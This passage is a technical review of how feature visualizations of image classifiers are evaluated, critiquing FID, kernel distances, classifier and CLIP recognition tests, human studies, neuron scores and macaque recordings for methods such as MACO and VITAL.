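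### Too few images for FID

Fel and colleagues describe FID as a comparison with natural images of the same class, but they presumably pooled the classes and compared all the visualizations with photographs from ImageNet's validation set. FID uses the covariance of each set of images. A single truck visualization has no covariance, and 500 images spread over many classes are too few to give a usable covariance for each class.

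Pooled FID doesn't depend on which class each visualization is meant to show. Swapping the labels of the truck and barber shop visualizations would leave it unchanged. The plausibility score, though less well known, is clearly better in this respect. It compares each visualization only with photographs of its own class, so swapping the labels would change the score.

A set of 500 images is also small for a space with 2,048 dimensions, because its features can vary in at most 499 directions. To see how much this could matter, suppose the features of photographs were independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A method that produced the average image 500 times would have an FID of 2,048, one for each missing unit of variance. Now draw $n = 500$ real photographs at random and compare them with the full collection of $d = 2{,}048$ features. Their total variance is still about $d$, but it is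 squeezed into about $n$ directions, which gives

$$\text{FID} \approx d + d - 2\sqrt{nd} \approx 2{,}070$$

By this measure, 500 genuine photographs would score no better than a single average image repeated 500 times. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because real features are correlated and most of their variance lies in far fewer directions, but the problem still occurs with real features. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) evaluated the same face generator with samples of different sizes. Its FID was 5.30 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, and 11.65 with 5,000 of each.

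Giving every method the same number of images doesn't fully solve this. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam et al., 2024) reports that the error from a small sample varies between models, and that changing the sample size can change their ranking. The MACO benchmark would be easier to interpret if it included the FID of 500 real photographs as a baseline. Without it, readers can't tell how much of a score like 230.68 comes from the visualizations and how much from the sample size.

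Cropping adds another uncertainty. Fel and colleagues cropped each 512-pixel visualization to its central 299 by 299 pixels, about a third of its area, before computing FID. They did this to avoid a bias toward the center of the image, but the score is therefore based on only part of each visualization, whereas a person would see all of it.

### VITAL's results depend on the feature network

Görgün and colleagues made three visualizations for each ImageNet class, so there were 3,000 images per method instead of 500. They tested five networks and computed FID twice for each, once from ResNet50's features and once from those of the network that produced the visualizations. They call both scores FID, although neither uses Inception-v3. In this table, MACO and Fourier images have a resolution of 224 pixels, and DeepInversion uses batches of 64. DeepInversion has no entry for the three networks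 without batch normalization.

| Network visualized | Features from | MACO | Fourier | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 360.74 | 422.44 | 35.76 | 58.79 |
| ConvNeXt | ResNet50 | 369.64 | 453.91 | – | 88.63 |
| ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt | 62.55 | 59.60 | – | 3.92 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 418.60 | 409.89 | 93.26 | 79.40 |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
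| ViT-L-16 | ResNet50 | 371.54 | 447.56 | – | 128.02 |
| ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-16 | 946.96 | 990.51 | – | 126.29 |
| ViT-L-32 | ResNet50 | 280.77 | 331.86 | – | 174.31 |
| ViT-L-32 | ViT-L-32 | 2318.90 | 1983.09 | – | 147.33 |

The ranking of methods can change with the network whose features are used for the comparison. In the ConvNeXt rows, MACO beats Fourier by 369.64 to 453.91 with ResNet50 features (lower is better), but Fourier beats MACO by 59.60 to 62.55 on the same images with ConvNeXt's own features. The order also flips for ViT-L-32. For DenseNet121, whether DeepInversion or VITAL comes first depends on the feature network.

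The main text of Görgün and colleagues' paper says its FIDs were computed from ResNet50 features, but the numbers in its main table come from each visualized network's own features. The longer table in the supplement shows this by listing both sets side by side. Elsewhere the paper describes FID as a score based on the visualized network, so the sentence about ResNet50 is probably the mistake. MACO outperforms Fourier on ConvNeXt under ResNet50 features, but a reader who believed that sentence would conclude the opposite.

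The paper also claims that VITAL's FIDs are over an order of magnitude better than other methods'. With each network's own features, this holds against MACO and Fourier for ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32, but for the other three networks VITAL's FIDs are about six to eight times lower. With ResNet50 features, VITAL's FID is 1.6 to 6.1 times lower than the better of the two. DeepInversion has a lower FID than VITAL on ResNet50.

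VITAL still beats MACO and Fourier in every row, so that part of the ranking doesn't depend on the feature network. But as with path similarity, VITAL partly optimizes what the score measures, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. DeepInversion's penalty on means and variances is even closer to FID. When the features come from the visualized network, both methods are scored on something similar to what they optimized. ResNet50 features are a fairer test for the other four networks, but not an independent one, because all five were trained on ImageNet.

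DeepInversion's FID on ResNet50 rises from 35.76 to 123.77 when it creates one image at a time instead of 64 together. An image created alone has to reproduce all of the training set's variance, which a batch can spread across its images. Variety across the batch probably accounts for some of the low score of 35.76.

A test with different numbers of reference photographs shows more directly that FID can improve while the target class becomes harder to recognize. VITAL normally uses 50 photographs per class. With five, its FID on ResNet50 improved from 58.79 to 40.30, but the share of images in which a separate model recognized the target class fell from 66.62% to 57.60%. The one-dimensional example suggests a reason. VITAL averages the sorted activations of its references, so a large reference set pulls each visualization toward the average truck and reduces the variation between images.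 With five references, the visualizations keep more of the peculiarities of individual photographs, and this extra variation improves FID even if the truck becomes harder to recognize.

Resolution also affected the scores. Görgün and colleagues thought MACO's images were easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224, but on ResNet50 their FID worsened from 360.74 to 494.57. Fourier scored better at the higher resolution, with 430.58. A researcher could therefore reverse the ranking of these two methods by changing the image size, even with the same feature network.

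FID does rise, as it should, with some kinds of damage. When Görgün and colleagues corrupted VITAL's reference images to increasing degrees, the FID rose from 58.79 to 72.73, 86.73 and finally 113.30. FID can therefore help detect a method that has gone badly wrong, but this is much easier than ranking methods that work in different ways.

### How FID depends on ImageNet classes

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues investigated why FID sometimes ranks generators differently than people do. They suspected that the cause was the features FID uses, which come from Inception-v3. That network learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, and its last features are one linear step away from the class logits. Its training didn't reward keeping information that doesn't help with that task.

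Maps of which regions in generated face images most influence Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) showed that these regions usually lay outside the face. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the regions coincided with the object the classifier predicted, such as a seat belt or a bow tie.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tried to lower FID without making better images. They generated 250,000 faces, weighted them to make the set's FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 images according to those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, although neither the generator nor the images themselves had changed. For a set of images of places, it fell by 72%. The selected images didn't look clearly better than the rest. When they recomputed the distance for faces with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the reweighting had lowered it by only 4%.

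The lesson doesn't fully apply to feature visualization. Sensitivity to seat belts is a distraction in a study of faces, but when we study truck visualizations, we want the distance to be sensitive to the truck class because that class is the subject.

A more important weakness here is that FID measures closeness in the features of an ImageNet classifier, and all the methods in these benchmarks push images toward the features of such a classifier. An image can therefore move closer to photographs in that space by acquiring textures that classifiers respond to, without looking more like the target class to people. DeepInversion may be an example, since it has the best FID on ResNet50 even though its dogs are hard to recognize.

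Using a different ImageNet classifier for the features gives only limited protection. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose faces to lower the Inception-based distance, the ResNet-50 distance also fell, by 37%. They recommend confirming any improvement in FID with a network that didn't learn from ImageNet labels. They consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run and generally useful for tuning settings, but not for comparing very different architectures. VITAL and MACO differ at least as much as such architectures do, and the test with five references shows that FID can mislead even when only one setting changes.

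FID also depends on how the images are prepared and which version of the network is used. The same faces had an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow version of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with the PyTorch version. *TRIG* (2026), a paper on judging texture in generated images, adds that ordinary resizing and compression can change the score. FIDs from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and MACO's 230.68 should not be compared with VITAL's 58.79.

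### Replacing the distance, the features, or both

Researchers have proposed replacements for both halves of FID. A kernel distance removes the means and covariances. It uses a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two images, and computes

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are real images, $y$ and $y'$ are generated ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs. If the two sets have the same distribution, an image is as similar to members of the other set as to members of its own, and the result is 0. KID, the Kernel Inception Distance, applies this idea to Inception features. CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed, applies it to CLIP features with the kernel

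$$k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and $x$ and $y$ stand for the feature vectors.

Jayasumana and colleagues object to FID because its formula assumes that the features follow a normal distribution. Three statistical tests rejected that assumption for Inception features of ordinary photographs. To show the possible consequences, they compared a two-dimensional normal distribution with four clusters, which they moved further and further apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet formula gave 0 every time, while the kernel distance rose at every step.

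I think the main benefit of a kernel distance for feature visualization is that it works with few images, because the estimate only averages over pairs of images and needs no covariance matrix with millions of entries. Someone could compare ten truck visualizations with the 50 truck photographs in ImageNet's validation set, then do the same for every other class, so that each visualization is again compared with its own target class. The estimates for individual classes would be noisy, but their average over hundreds of classes could be quite stable.

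However, a kernel distance doesn't separate variety from accuracy. In the one-dimensional example, a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ gives 0.16 for the method that repeats the average truck and 0.18 for the one with shifted trucks. This distinguishes the two methods little better than FID, which is 1 for both. Precision and recall, which *TRIG* lists among the complementary measures, would suit this purpose better because they score realism and variety separately.

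The choice of feature network seems to matter more than the choice of distance formula. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) collected 207,000 judgments from over 1,000 people, who saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. The generated images came from 41 models. FID didn't track how often people mistook generated images for real ones, and it underrated diffusion models in particular. With any one feature network, the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the 41 models in essentially the same order.

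A smaller experiment by Jayasumana and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared a text-to-image model with a version that stopped refining its images early. Raters preferred the full model's images in 92.5% of comparisons and the early-stopped version's in 6.9%. CMMD also ranked the full model higher, but FID gave the early-stopped version the better score (18.42 versus 21.40), and so did KID. KID uses a kernel distance, as CMMD does, so the misranking probably comes from the Inception features rather than the choice of distance.

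The two teams disagree about which features to use instead. Jayasumana and colleagues chose a large CLIP model. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, and consider a smaller CLIP model suboptimal. Their heat maps suggest that CLIP features mostly reflect the main objects, while DINOv2 features also reflect the structure of the whole image. DINOv2 features therefore seem more likely to reveal the fault in a truck visualization with forty overlapping wheels, which has the right objects in an impossible arrangement. Otherwise, CLIP's focus on the main object might be no disadvantage for a truck visualization. It would be sensible to report results with both models and check whether the methods rank in the same order.

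Neither would suit every network. *M3-Score* (2026), which concerns generated medical scans, points out that CLIP learned from natural images and lacks the knowledge to judge anatomy. The same objection applies to visualizations of networks that classify tissue slides.

The images in these human studies also differ from feature visualizations. Stein and colleagues tested generators whose best output people often mistook for photographs, but nobody would mistake a feature visualization for one. Görgün and colleagues compare some of VITAL's images to Édouard Manet's paintings and argue that the style doesn't prevent viewers from understanding them. A distance that tracks photographic realism perfectly would still give a painterly image of a truck a worse score for its style, even if everyone could recognize the truck.

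## Do other models and people recognize the class?

A recognition test shows visualizations to an observer and counts how often the observer picks the target class. It directly measures whether an observer would call a truck visualization a "truck", which a distance to real photographs can't measure. The observer can be the visualized network, another ImageNet classifier, a model such as CLIP that learned from captions, or a person. A correct answer is stronger evidence that the image resembles the class when the observer has less in common with the network whose gradients shaped the image.

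### The visualized network

Görgün and colleagues ran each visualization through the network that had produced it and counted how often the target class came first. They also had CLIP choose among the 1,000 class names. These are the percentages for ResNet50:

| Images | Target class first, ResNet50 | Target class first, CLIP | Target class in CLIP's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 69.11 | 92.23 |
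| MACO | 29.43 | 12.87 | 29.73 |
| Fourier | 21.30 | 6.73 | 18.27 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 29.90 | 55.20 |
| VITAL | 99.90 | 66.62 | 92.56 |

DeepInversion minimizes a classification loss that ResNet50 computes, so its 100% accuracy mainly shows that the optimization worked. Yin and colleagues also got 100% accuracy on generated images from their ResNet-50, which classifies only 76.1% of real photographs correctly.

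VITAL's basic loss doesn't include the class logit, which makes its 99.90% look more impressive. But this score also follows from the loss. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last block over all positions and computes the logits from those averages, $g(x)$, as $Wg(x) + b$. VITAL matches sorted activations, and sorting doesn't change an average, so a perfect match in the last block would give

$$W g(x) + b = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( W g(x_n) + b \right)$$

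where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the references. The visualization would have the average logits of 50 truck photographs. The truck logit will nearly always be the highest in that average, even if ResNet50 gets several of the photographs wrong.

The same arithmetic explains why this score barely changes when the references include images from outside the class. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 such images, ResNet50 still recognized 99.93% of the visualizations, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.62% to 47.30%.

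A model's accuracy on its own visualizations is weak evidence that other models will recognize the class. DenseNet121 is the clearest example. It classified 100% of its DeepInversion images correctly and only 9.20% of its MACO images, a roughly elevenfold difference, yet CLIP recognized 10.00% of the former and 9.33% of the latter. ResNet50's accuracy on its own images also failed to reflect the effect of batch size. It recognized every DeepInversion image whether the method made 64 together or one at a time, but CLIP's accuracy was 29.90% for the batches and 4.73% for the single images.

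A low score can be more informative, because we wouldn't expect a network to misclassify an image optimized for it. This can happen with MACO because it raises the target logit without holding the others down. In an example from Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 gave a MACO image for "Maltese dog" a probability of 0.41 for silky terrier and 0.20 for coral reef. They attribute such errors to irrelevant features in the images. That seems right for the coral reef, but an accurate visualization can also be misclassified. For example, a picture of bare ribbed panels might raise the truck logit a great deal and the radiator logit even more.

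### Other ImageNet classifiers

Fel and colleagues tested their visualizations on six classifiers that were not used to make them. They define transferability as the share of visualizations that other classifiers assign to the target class. This test filters out much of the meaningless static. Yin and colleagues compared DeepInversion with DeepDream, which is the same procedure without the penalty on channel statistics. ResNet-50 classified every image from both methods correctly. Four other networks recognized 80.1% to 94.4% of the DeepInversion images, but only 6.7% to 28.0% of the DeepDream images.

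The table gives the transferability results from the MACO benchmark, with MACO's percentage first in each cell and Fourier's second.

| Classifier | Images from FlexiViT | Images from ViT | Images from ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
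| ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |

MACO wins all 18 comparisons, usually by a wide margin, but the percentages depend on the classifier. Xception recognized 61% of the Fourier images from FlexiViT, while EfficientNet recognized only 25%, so testing with just one classifier could make the same images look mediocre or poor. Transferability and distance can also rank images differently. MACO's images from ResNetV2 transferred best, although they had the worst FID of the three sets.

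The ranking of feature visualization methods can change with the network being visualized. *Plug-In Inversion* (2022) optimizes a class image under random shifts of position and color while enlarging it in stages. The paper compares this method with DeepDream, using one image per class and a large collection of convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLPs, another network design. When the images were made from a vision transformer, all the other models recognized more of the new method's images than of DeepDream's. When they were made from an MLP, most models still did better on the new method's images, but a few did much better on DeepDream's, and the average accuracy was about equal.

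High transferability rules out static that works on only one network, but not features that all ImageNet classifiers share. If most of ImageNet's truck photographs show roads, six classifiers might all label an image that is mostly road as a truck.

If only one classifier mistakes wrinkled curtains for truck panels, the other six should be much less likely to classify an image that exposes the mistake as a truck, so the image's transferability would be low. For debugging a single network, a moderate score may therefore be better than a perfect one.

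### CLIP

CLIP is a more independent test because it didn't learn from ImageNet's labels. Görgün and colleagues inserted each class name into 80 templates to make phrases such as "a photo of a truck". They converted the phrases into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and averaged them into one vector per class. CLIP's image encoder then converted each visualization into a vector, and the class whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to it counted as CLIP's answer.

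Random guessing among 1,000 class names would be right 0.1% of the time, so even Fourier's 6.73% on ResNet50 shows that its images contain some information about their class. VITAL scores close to photographs, and on the vision transformer ViT-L-16 it scores higher, with 68.17% against 64.78%. As with path similarity, an image can outscore photographs just by being typical of its class.

VITAL's score also benefits from its 50 reference photographs per class, which already contain everything CLIP needs to recognize a truck. The score fell only from 66.62% to 61.63% when the references came from ImageNet's test set instead of its training set, so VITAL doesn't depend on photographs the network was trained on. A more informative control would run VITAL on a network with random weights. If CLIP still recognized many of the images, the photographs would account for much of the score.

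CLIP is a weaker substitute for people when images are large. Its accuracy on MACO's ResNet50 images was 12.87% at 224 pixels but only 1.60% at 1,024 pixels, the size that Görgün and colleagues found easier to read. A likely reason is that this version of CLIP shrinks every picture to 224 pixels, which blurs small details that a person could inspect up close.

### Why MACO's results differ between papers

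In the MACO paper, other classifiers recognized the method's images 48% to 97% of the time. When Görgün and colleagues reran MACO, the visualized networks themselves recognized only 9.20% to 66.07% of the images, and CLIP recognized 3.93% to 17.53%. CLIP is a harder test than an ImageNet classifier, but that can't explain why the visualized networks' scores were also lower. Other networks are unlikely to recognize 90% of a set of images if the network that produced them recognizes only 30%, so the two teams must have generated quite different images.

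| Setting | Fel and colleagues | Görgün and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks visualized | FlexiViT, ViT, ResNetV2 | ResNet50, ConvNeXt, DenseNet121, ViT-L-16, ViT-L-32 |
| Image size | 512 pixels | 224 and 1,024 pixels |
| Number of images | 500 | 3,000 |
| Optimizer | NAdam | Adam |
| Transformations for Fourier | ten | MACO's two |
| Recognition by | six other ImageNet classifiers | the visualized network and CLIP |

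Both teams used a learning rate of 1.0, the same added noise, and random crops that covered about a quarter of the image on average. Fel and colleagues ran 256 steps, while Görgün and colleagues don't report how many they ran. Image size alone probably isn't the cause, since 512 pixels lies between two sizes that both gave poor results. The choice of network may matter more. With the same settings in the rerun, ConvNeXt recognized 66.07% of its own MACO images and DenseNet121 only 9.20%.

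The rerun is also a poor test of the standard Fourier recipe, because it used only two random transformations and the recipe depends on many to suppress noise. Fel and colleagues have released MACO visualizations of a ResNet50 for all ImageNet classes, and running the CLIP test on those could settle part of the disagreement.

### People

Görgün and colleagues recruited 58 volunteers for an online study in three parts. Most were between 25 and 34.

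In the first part, participants read the names of ten classes and rated how well each method's visualization reflected each class, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). In the second part, for each of ten neurons inside the network, they saw the image crops that activated the neuron most and rated how well the visualizations from VITAL and MACO matched them. In the third part, they described each of nine unlabeled images in a word or short phrase. Three versions of this part assigned the methods to the classes differently, so nobody could use one method's image as a hint for another's. For example, one group saw VITAL's image of espresso, another saw DeepInversion's and the last saw MACO's.

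VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two parts. For the third part, the researchers used a text encoder to convert each description and the true class name into vectors, then measured how similar they were. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. At the fifth percentile, its similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

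The first part reveals the class. Anyone who has just read "truck" will look for wheels and a cab, and may find them in a texture that otherwise suggests nothing. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The ratings can still show which method people prefer, but not whether anyone would have recognized the class without being told.

The second part shows participants the answer in pictures. It also favors VITAL, because participants rated resemblance to the same kind of crops that VITAL, unlike MACO, uses as references. This is a fair test of whether VITAL imitates its references successfully, but a much weaker test of whether a visualization shows what the neuron responds to, since the crops may share a background that has no effect on the neuron.

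Free naming is the only task that doesn't give people the answer, so its results are the study's best evidence that people recognize VITAL's images. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret because answers are scored by similarity. Someone who writes "coffee" for espresso or "dog" for a particular breed gets partial credit, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the answers were right. Without the average similarity of two unrelated class names, we don't know how high a wild guess would score. Counting correct answers would have been easier to understand. Nine classes are also a small sample of the 1,000.

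Free naming is also stricter than many real uses require. A participant who described a truck visualization as "metal shutters" would score badly, though that description might immediately help them notice the barber shop's curtain. Görgün and colleagues also ran a forced-choice study in which 42 people predicted a unit's response instead of naming a class.

### Neurons without a class name

Most neurons inside a network have no name that CLIP or a person could match to a visualization. For these neurons, Görgün and colleagues took two scores from *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to check verbal descriptions of neurons. For the description "striped fur", CoSy generates many images of striped fur and compares the neuron's responses to them with its responses to ordinary photographs, called controls.

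The first score is the AUC, or area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

Here $A_0$ holds the neuron's $n$ responses to the controls, $A_1$ holds its $m$ responses to the synthetic images, and $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 when the synthetic image wins and 0 otherwise. As *LINE* (2026), a paper on describing neurons in words, explains, this is the probability that a random synthetic image activates the neuron more than a random control does. The second score, MAD (mean activation difference), uses the size of the responses:

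$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean}(A_1) - \text{mean}(A_0)}{\text{standard deviation of } A_0}$$

An AUC of 0.5 means that a synthetic image scores higher than the image it is compared with half the time. Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on class outputs, whose correct descriptions they knew. On ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 for the true class names and 0.47 for random ones.

Görgün and colleagues applied the scores to 90 neurons in ResNet50, with three visualizations per neuron in place of the generated drawings:

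| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.3073 | −0.8120 |
| MACO | 0.2561 | −0.9678 |
| VITAL | 0.5556 | 0.1587 |

MACO's AUC of 0.2561 means that its images activated the neurons less than the controls did in about three quarters of the comparisons. The controls were the 50 real images that activate each neuron most. Görgün and colleagues say that they follow CoSy's setup, but CoSy uses a broad selection of photographs instead. A visualization that activated a neuron more than all but the top 50 of 1.2 million photographs would have an AUC of 0 in this test and above 0.9999 against random photographs. A low AUC here therefore doesn't mean that the image fails to activate the neuron. In MAD terms, MACO's images activated the neurons less than the average top photograph did, by nearly one standard deviation of the top photographs' activations.

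The result is still disappointing for methods designed only to maximize the response. Geirhos and colleagues found that feature visualizations usually cause larger activations than natural images do, so a successful run of MACO or Fourier should have an AUC near 1. The low scores are further evidence that something in the rerun made these two methods perform worse. VITAL imitates its references instead of maximizing the response. Its AUC of 0.5556 is close to the score of about 0.5 that a perfect imitation would get by tying with the controls.

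Neither score measures whether anyone can understand the picture, because both use only the neuron's own response. Static from plain gradient ascent could easily reach an AUC of 1. For a neuron without a name, these scores play the same role as self-recognition does for a class and have the same weakness.

### Neurons in visual cortex

Neuroscientists have also used feature accentuation on the visual system of monkeys, an observer much further removed from the network. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from two macaques, in regions of inferotemporal cortex (IT) that respond to faces. IT is a late stage of visual processing.

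They first showed a monkey 800 photographs and fitted a weighted sum of a network's activations to predict the firing at each recording site. Such a sum is a direction in a layer, so feature accentuation can raise or lower it, just as it can a unit's activation. They then made 11 versions of each of ten new photographs, with predicted firing ranging from well below to well above the response to the original. The next day they showed these images to the same monkey and correlated the predicted and recorded firing.

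They did this with two versions of ResNet-50, the standard network and a robust version trained to resist adversarial examples. Both predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The table gives the average correlation for the accentuated images over the five most reliable sites in each monkey.

| Monkey | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.855 | 0.470 |
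| Second | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The robust network's images changed the contours of faces, while the standard network's images mostly changed textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

This is unusually strong evidence that accentuated images can contain features that matter outside the network that produced them, because it didn't rely on human ratings or on another classifier trained on the same labels. The weak result for the standard network isn't evidence that its visualizations were wrong, since they revealed that the network was a poor model of the neuron. If the network predicts firing from fur texture, an accentuation full of fur texture accurately shows what it uses.

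Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a larger version of the experiment with five macaques, ten networks, and recordings from IT and two earlier visual areas. Most networks again predicted responses to photographs about equally well, and the robust ones again controlled the neurons best, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model can predict a neuron's responses well and still fail to produce images that drive it. Prediction uses the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the features $x$ in photographs, while synthesis moves an image along $w$ itself. Photographs vary little in their fine, high-frequency detail, so a large error in the weight on that detail hardly affects prediction, but it does affect the synthesized image.

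A model can predict a neuron's responses to photographs almost perfectly and still be wrong about how the neuron responds when an image is changed along the model's weights. Suppose a neuron's response equals feature 1, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. Feature 2 is independent of feature 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.01, but the fitted weights are $w = (1, 3)$. On photographs, the model's predictions correlate with the true response at 0.9996. If an image moves one unit along $w$, the model predicts a rise of $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$, but feature 1 grows by only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so the neuron's response rises a tenth as much as predicted. In a real recording, noise could easily hide a change that small.

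According to this theory, the amount of data affects which weights are estimated badly, and 800 photographs is few for a network with thousands of features. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), a separate study of IT, fitted a robust ResNet-50 to responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Repeating the comparison with that much data would show whether the standard network's disadvantage shrinks.

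Activating a neuron is also different from recognizing an object, and robust networks don't necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers.

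Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%. The average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers matches any given choice, but none of the four did clearly better than the rest. This constraint doesn't apply to the 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

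## Can an image resemble the class and still misrepresent the network?

An image that looks like its target class scores well on both distance to real photographs and recognition tests, whether or not the network uses what the image shows. A photograph of a boat, for example, does about as well as an image can on both, even though it would look the same for any other network. A photograph reveals something about a network only if it was chosen using the network's responses, as dataset examples are.

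Suppose a network recognizes boats by the water around them. Describe each image by three features (hull, sail and water), and let the average boat photograph be $(1,1,1)$. If the boat logit depends on water alone, a faithful visualization shows water and nothing else. That image is $(0,0,1)$, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ from the average boat, while a picture of a complete boat on water has a distance of 0. More generally, if a class has $m$ typical features of equal strength and the network uses $k$ of them, an image that shows only those $k$ has a distance of

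$$\sqrt{m-k}$$

from the class average. The narrower the shortcut, the worse the faithful image scores. Class similarity is therefore least trustworthy for the networks that most need debugging.

The conflict is smaller if the distance uses the visualized network's own features, as MACO's plausibility score does, and the network doesn't encode hulls. This probably doesn't help much with an ImageNet classifier. Its layers are shared by 1,000 classes, so they may well encode hulls and sails even if the boat logit doesn't depend on them.

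The same problem affects comparisons between methods, because a learned prior or a set of boat photographs can make an image look like a boat with very little information from the classifier.

### Evidence from MACO and VITAL

Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their benchmark for this reason. They also concede that a visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and that it might then score worse on their measures.

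The concession applies to MACO's images as well as to the scores. The squared magnitudes of an image's waves determine its autocorrelation, which measures how well the image matches a shifted copy of itself:

$$A(d) = \sum_{p} x(p)\,x(p+d) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r^2)(d)$$

Here $p$ runs over pixel positions, $d$ is the shift, and pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. MACO fixes $r$, so all its images of a given size have the same autocorrelation, whether they show a truck or a barber shop. An image filled with evenly spaced ribs matches itself almost perfectly when shifted by one rib, so its autocorrelation has a peak at that shift. The average photograph has no such peak. MACO therefore can't fill the frame with regular ribs, even if the truck logit responds only to ribs. It can still draw ribs in one area if the rest of the image keeps the overall autocorrelation the same.

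The ablation of MACO on FlexiViT, in which the logit more than doubled while plausibility worsened, is weaker evidence of a conflict than it appears. Cropping and noise held the logit down, but they also suppress static. Static easily raises a logit, so the higher logit of images made without these transformations doesn't necessarily make them more faithful. The Fourier recipe had a lower logit and worse plausibility than full MACO, so the two don't always trade off.

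In a more direct example from VITAL, Görgün and colleagues visualized ResNet50's output for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, in two ways. The ordinary version matches the activations of agaric photographs and shows a whole mushroom. The other version weights each activation by its relevance to the agaric logit and mainly shows the cap and spore color. They describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning, because people also use the stem to recognize a mushroom.

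VITAL's benchmark scores for class outputs come from the version without relevance weights, which Görgün and colleagues themselves consider less faithful.

### Arguments for using real images

VITAL uses the network's activations to select reference patches for inner neurons, so the patches for a neuron that responds to water will show water. These patches already contain information about the network, which is one defense of using reference images. The defense doesn't hold for class outputs, because their references are random photographs with the right label, so the network doesn't influence the choice.

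Relevance weights work better for class outputs. In the boat example, they would keep the water, because the logit depends on it, and let the hull and sail fade. But the visualization is only as reliable as the attribution method that produces the weights. VITAL uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it. If that division is wrong, the image will omit features the network relies on and may still look convincing.

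Images without a strong prior also mislead people. A network's response to static doesn't explain what it does with photographs, and the Fourier recipe's low path similarity on InceptionV1 suggests that moderate priors don't fully solve this problem. Some information from real images seems necessary, and it matters whether that information differs between classes.

MACO uses the same average magnitude spectrum for every class, so anything truck-like in a MACO image must have come through the network. CLIP's better-than-chance accuracy on MACO's images is therefore real evidence about what the network has learned, but we can't say the same of VITAL's higher score.

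### Randomizing the network's weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing attribution maps by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checking whether the maps change. Several attribution methods failed this test, producing maps that looked the same after the weights were randomized and so couldn't be explaining what the trained network had learned.

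*Feature Accentuation* applies the check to a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The paper accentuates the photograph toward the four logits that the photograph activated most, all for bird classes, and repeats this with more and more layers randomized. With the trained weights, the photograph changed toward each target bird. Once some layers were random, it changed toward seemingly arbitrary things, and with more random layers it stopped changing.

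Feature accentuation therefore passes the test, but the test used only one photograph, and the evidence is a grid of images that readers have to judge by eye.

The end of the experiment is also hard to interpret. The penalty strength stayed at $\lambda = 0.1$ throughout. In another experiment in the same paper, InceptionV1 and VGG11 needed different values of $\lambda$, though one value worked for many images within a network. A randomized network probably needs its own value too. The photograph may have stopped changing only because the penalty had become too strong for the weakened logit. Retuning $\lambda$ at each stage would make the check more convincing.

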